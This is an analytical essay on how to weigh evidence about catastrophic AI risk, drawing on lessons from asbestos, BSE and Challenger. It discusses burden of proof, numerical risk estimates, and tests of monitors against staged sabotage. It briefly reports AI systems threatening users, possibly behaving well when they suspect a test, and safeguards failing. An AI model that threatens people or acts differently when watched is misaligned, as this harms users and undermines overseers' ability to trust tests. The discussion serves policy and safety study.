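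The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* lists six hazards, including asbestos, benzene and ionising radiation, whose immediate effects people noticed before the delayed ones, sometimes many decades before. The agency suggests that one known harm is a reason to suspect others, but warns that the absence of early harm is not reassuring. The gases that damaged the ozone layer had no such early effects, and neither did BSE, the cattle disease that can kill people who eat infected beef. By the same reasoning, the AI incidents of 2026 are a reason to expect worse ones, and a year without incidents would not be very reassuring.

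BSE also shows how officials can mistake a lack of research for evidence of safety. British vets identified the disease in 1986, and the government said that cows did not pass it to their calves. Researchers began testing this only in 1989, and eventually found that cows could. The agency describes this as misreading "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". Anthropic made a milder version of this mistake in February 2026, when it relied partly on earlier models' good record and had not noticed a break-in from the previous month in its own files.

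The agency blames many regulatory failures on regulators' dependence on information that producers create and own. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an early AI example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. The paper adds that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write about dangers in internal documents, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If companies follow this advice, some of the evidence is never written down, so later lawsuits can't reveal it the way they revealed the asbestos files.

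### Where the comparison breaks down

Investigators could count the deaths from asbestos once they occurred. The counts also applied to later workers because the fibres stayed the same, whereas AI models change within months.

AI researchers are better off in another respect, because they can repeat events under different conditions. Anthropic could rerun its models from chosen points in the transcripts of its 2026 incidents, while doctors had no way to see how the same asbestos weaver would have fared with less dust. Researchers can also make thousands of copies of a model and stage attacks on its safeguards within days.

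Nobody can stage an AI catastrophe as a test. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Engineers neglected warnings before the last flight partly because of this record, although nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The disaster killed everyone on board, but NASA found the faulty part, redesigned it and flew other shuttles. After a global catastrophe, there might be nobody able to investigate and try again.

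Extinction would leave nobody to consult the historical record, so anyone who does consult it will find that humanity has survived, however large the risk was. Treating that survival as evidence of low risk repeats, on a larger scale, the error of asbestos workers who took comfort from healthy pensioners. The problem is less severe for catastrophes that most people would survive, because the absence of such catastrophes from the record is real, if weak, evidence that the risk is low.

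### Four claims inside one

A developer who calls a model safe is usually making several claims at once:

| Claim | What would contradict it | Can people observe this now? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Someone gets the model to do the task | Yes, if the task is safe and legal to try |
| The safeguards hold | A real or staged attack gets past them | Yes, with access to the safeguards |
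| The model has no harmful tendencies | The model does harm that nobody asked for | In part, because a model may behave well when it suspects a test |
| A catastrophe is therefore unlikely | A catastrophe | No, but people can refute the claims that support it |

One success shows that a model has an ability, but failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a more skilled tester might succeed, or further training might bring out an ability that was already there. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A false claim about weapons could also survive longer than a false claim about hacking, because testers can try hacking directly by asking a model to break into a practice computer system, but they cannot ask a team to build a new biological weapon with it.

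Claims about safeguards are the easiest to test, especially if the developer gives a number. If a developer says its monitor catches 99% of sabotage attempts and testers stage 300, about three should get through. If ten do, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a monitor that good would miss ten or more in only about one in 1,000 such tests. If none do, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the true miss rate, at least for attempts like those the testers thought of.

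Some safeguards fail for simpler reasons, as Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did when they were not running on its contractors' chats. Anthropic could prove the gap existed by checking whether the filters were switched on, without anyone having to build a weapon.

Harmful tendencies are harder to establish because developers can explain bad behaviour in more than one way. *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much* (Masley, 2026) describes the same difficulty in physics. Under Newton's first law, an object keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it. If an object slowed down in an experiment for no visible reason, physicists would reasonably look for a hidden force before giving up the law. Anthropic first explained its incidents by saying that the models believed they were in a simulation. This explanation served the same purpose as the hidden force, because the company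 could keep thinking that its models had no serious tendency to harm people until the reruns made the explanation less convincing. The company's view was refutable to a degree, but testing it took more than one observation.

The chance of a catastrophe depends on all of these claims. For a model acting on its own, the risk is

*a* × *t* × *s* × *k*,

where *a* is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability, *t* the chance that it would then try to use it, *s* the chance that the safeguards would then fail, and *k* the chance that this failure would lead to a catastrophe. If each is one in ten, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that testers demonstrate the ability and defeat the safeguards, so that *a* and *s* are both 1. The risk rises to 1 in 100. A developer could keep its old estimate only by finding new reasons to think that *t* or *k* is smaller.

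People can hold a developer to its broadest claim this way without waiting for the event, but this doesn't refute the claim, since some people would call 1 in 100 low. Refuting a premise removes a reason to believe the conclusion but does not prove the conclusion false. In May 2026, for example, METR rejected Anthropic's evidence on automated research but accepted the conclusion on other grounds.

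### What a quiet year would show

Suppose a developer puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and a critic puts it at 5%. Both expect next year to be quiet. The developer gives a quiet year a 99.9% chance and the critic gives it 95%, so a quiet year favours the developer by only 1.05 to 1. If the developer's estimate is *p*₁ and the critic's is *p*₂, then *n* quiet years favour the developer by

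[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂)]ⁿ to 1.

| Critic's estimate of the annual risk | Evidence from one quiet year, in the developer's favour | Quiet years needed for 20-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 to 1 | About 330 |
| 5% | 1.05 to 1 | 60 |
| 10% | 1.11 to 1 | 29 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 5 |

If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, that will not vindicate the developer or force the critic to admit a mistake. Only people who say a catastrophe is highly likely soon risk being proved wrong if none occurs. A critic who thinks the risk is rising could also dismiss most of the years without a catastrophe as evidence about weaker models.

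A catastrophe would immediately favour the critic's estimate over the other by 50 to 1, but by then the critic's warning would be too late to help.

### Whether to put a number on the risk

Most developers describe catastrophic risk in words. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that this hides how little the developers know. They published the essay through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, but the essay gives only their own views. They reviewed five frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that none of the companies had a way to estimate the total risk that remained after all its precautions, including the risk from dangers nobody had thought of.

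Collman and colleagues compare the task to crossing a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those they still cannot detect. They think the frameworks mostly address dangers people can already detect. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger was not yet well understood. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage. But poor understanding is a reason to think the risk could be large, so it cannot justify leaving the risk out.

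They also add words that they think the companies left out. Google DeepMind's framework describes precautions for models that "pose" severe risks, and they change this to models that the company *assesses* to pose them. The revised wording excludes dangerous models that pass the company's tests. A developer that ignores this difference treats a test result as the model's real ability.

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical risk estimates, even if they are guesses, so that other people can criticise them. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. Their complaint about missing numbers still applies to Anthropic's August 2026 report, although the company now at least argues that its list of dangers is sufficient. But Collman and colleagues do not meet their own standard when they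 write that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and that nobody should need a formal risk assessment to see this.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say they think estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction do more harm than good. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact because they have recorded thousands of small ones and understand the physics that connects them, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only guess.

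Guesses about the risk from AI differ widely. In a 2022 tournament that lasted for months, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants tried to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds.

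Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot show whether their estimates of AI catastrophe are reliable. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. They calculate that, with ordinary scoring rules, it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to show which is better.

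That calculation overstates the problem because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that are not rare. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If the questions were only about very rare events, a few hundred would be enough to identify a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million, because 300 events that each had a 1% chance would all fail to happen only about 5% of the time. People could therefore test whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers in general. The objection about past cases is more serious, because someone who is good at predicting rare floods or bank failures may still know nothing about AI.

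Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that parts of the danger have precedents. AI already outperforms people in some fields, existing systems have pursued aims their makers did not intend, and more capable species have driven others to extinction. He suggests estimating the probability of each part and multiplying the estimates. This makes the reasoning easier to examine, but disagreements about each part still compound, as they do when people estimate how close an AI incident came to a catastrophe.

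Collman and colleagues disagree with the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor partly because they expect critics to attack a numerical risk estimate, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect officials to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the head of the American consumer protection agency called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They do not object to forecasts that clearly explain their method and evidence, and they think forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's economic effects, can be useful. A developer that published its risk estimate with every assumption behind it would do much of what both groups ask.

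Many people fear that AI will automate AI research and then improve very quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now study this assumption directly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they say they take the possibility seriously and plan to test repeatedly, as models improve, whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the agents had written, though this result applies only to the agents they tested. Unlike a forecast of extinction, this premise can pass or fail a test within months.

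### Whether an untestable forecast can be reasonable

Masley agrees that nobody can now test whether advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, but does not think this matters much. Military planners forecast wars, and governments rely on theories of nuclear deterrence, without experiments that could prove them wrong. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, but that record is compatible with an annual risk as high as about 3.7%. Strategists still have to judge how likely nuclear war is, and they do so from what they know about weapons, governments and past crises.

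He thinks critics often confuse two meanings of "unscientific". A forecast can be untestable for now, or it can contradict established science, as a perpetual motion machine does. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are unscientific only in the first sense, because they do not require AI to do anything that physics forbids. He also objects to dismissing a whole theory because no single experiment could refute it, as he has seen people do with climate science.

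This is a good reason not to dismiss untestable warnings, but it supports untestable reassurances equally well. A developer could also say that its judgement of "low" risk rests on what it knows about its models and that nobody can demand an experiment. The quality of the reasoning separates a good untestable forecast from a bad one, and outsiders can judge that reasoning only if the forecaster discloses it.

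### What published reports add

Developers can reply that they do show their reasoning. Anthropic published two reviews with its first sabotage report, and the numbered claims in its later reports let critics identify exactly which step they reject. Outside criticism has also had some effect. METR criticised Anthropic's use of a survey, then published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report. Turner & Newall gave the public no comparable chance to examine its reasoning about asbestos.

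Cotra considers companies' claims about losing control of AI inadequate and too imprecise to verify or disprove. In her view, people do not yet agree on how large the risk is now, what the companies are doing about it, or how well those measures work. She also doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development.

She is right that the overall ratings are hard to refute, since Anthropic has never said where "low" ends. Her criticism applies less to some of the supporting claims, such as "these filters are running" and "agents cannot reach the internet from this sandbox", which were precise and proved false.

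Outsiders must also be able to check the claims. In August, Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the company's new risk report but had not. METR later reviewed parts of the report, though Anthropic could have vetoed publication of one review. A developer deserves some credit for inviting criticism, but critics can test only the information it shares with them.

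### Who has to prove what

Under a Swedish law of 1973, as the European Environment Agency summarises it, regulators needed only a scientific suspicion of risk to restrict a chemical, while the manufacturer had to show that it was safe beyond reasonable doubt. Usual statistical practice favours the manufacturer, because scientists normally accept no more than a 1-in-20 chance of a false alarm and often pay much less attention to the chance of missing a real harm.

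Neither standard works well for the claim that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, because neither side can prove its case and so the choice of who bears the burden of proof decides the outcome. No developer could prove the claim beyond reasonable doubt, so a strict reading of the Swedish rule would keep every powerful model off the market. If governments had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, they could never act before one happened.

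Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They argue that a government that limits what people may do owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that speculative probabilities are not good enough. They still favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but oppose restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would increase the risk. Readers of their essay pointed out that this belief is also uncertain.

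Tokson replies that regulators have long acted on dangers they could not measure, including pandemics and climate change. When a new technology might cause a catastrophe and the probabilities are unknown, he recommends choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, a rule known as maximin. The rule works if caution has only modest downsides, but it gives no clear answer if caution could also end in disaster, for example because a less careful country gets ahead.

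People who resist precaution often cite past false alarms. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, collected 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions. In about a third of them the danger was real, and in another third scientists had not settled the question. Most of the others did not qualify as false alarms for different reasons, such as regulators never having acted. Only four were false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

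The study counts a case as a false alarm only if later evidence gives high confidence that there was no harm, so it excludes every undecided case from the false alarms. Four of the 88 cases, or 5%, met this definition, but the share would be about 38% if all the undecided dangers turned out to be imaginary. The cases also came from critics' lists and not from a sample of all precautionary rules. The study therefore shows that critics' favourite examples are often poor ones, but it cannot show how often precaution is unnecessary.

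One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. In January, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Every new strain known until then had led to a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. It vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials feared they could not then distribute it in time.

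The officials learned of their mistake because a flu epidemic either arrives within a season or doesn't. Anthropic may never learn whether its May 2025 safeguards were necessary. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, a precaution against a rare AI catastrophe could remain undecided for centuries and never count as a false alarm. A low number of proven false alarms therefore doesn't support AI precautions in particular.

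Casper and colleagues try to avoid the impasse by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Some limit what developers may do with AI, much as food laws ban certain ingredients. Others govern how developers work, as labelling laws do. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is also a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence. They list 15 such rules, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, the creation of a government AI institute.

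Casper and colleagues were responding to a demand for "evidence-based" policy. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 colleagues argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues compare some of this language to statements that helped tobacco and oil companies delay regulation. They also note that five of the 17 had commercial affiliations that the article did not list. Those affiliations are relevant, but they do not make the argument wrong, and a high standard is sensible for such policies.

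A little arithmetic shows why the cost of a rule matters so much. Let *C* be its yearly cost, *H* the harm from a catastrophe, *p* the annual chance of one and *r* the share of that risk that the rule removes. The rule is worth its cost if

*r* × *p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*rH*).

Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $100 million a year and cuts the risk by a tenth is worthwhile if the annual risk is above 0.01%. A halt to some kinds of development that costs $100 billion a year and cuts the risk by half is worthwhile only if the annual risk is above 2%. People who disagree about whether the risk is 0.1% or 5% should still agree on the reporting rule if they accept the other figures. They will disagree about the halt, and they are unlikely to see enough years without a catastrophe to settle the disagreement.

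Rules that produce evidence can reveal models' abilities and behavior and how often safeguards fail, but they cannot supply a record of catastrophes. Better reporting will therefore not satisfy someone who insists on that record before accepting any restriction. It would be more reasonable to ask developers to prove what they can test. A company can show that its filters are running and that its monitors caught 300 out of 300 staged attacks. It is better placed to do this than any regulator, and someone with access can disprove its claims if they are false.
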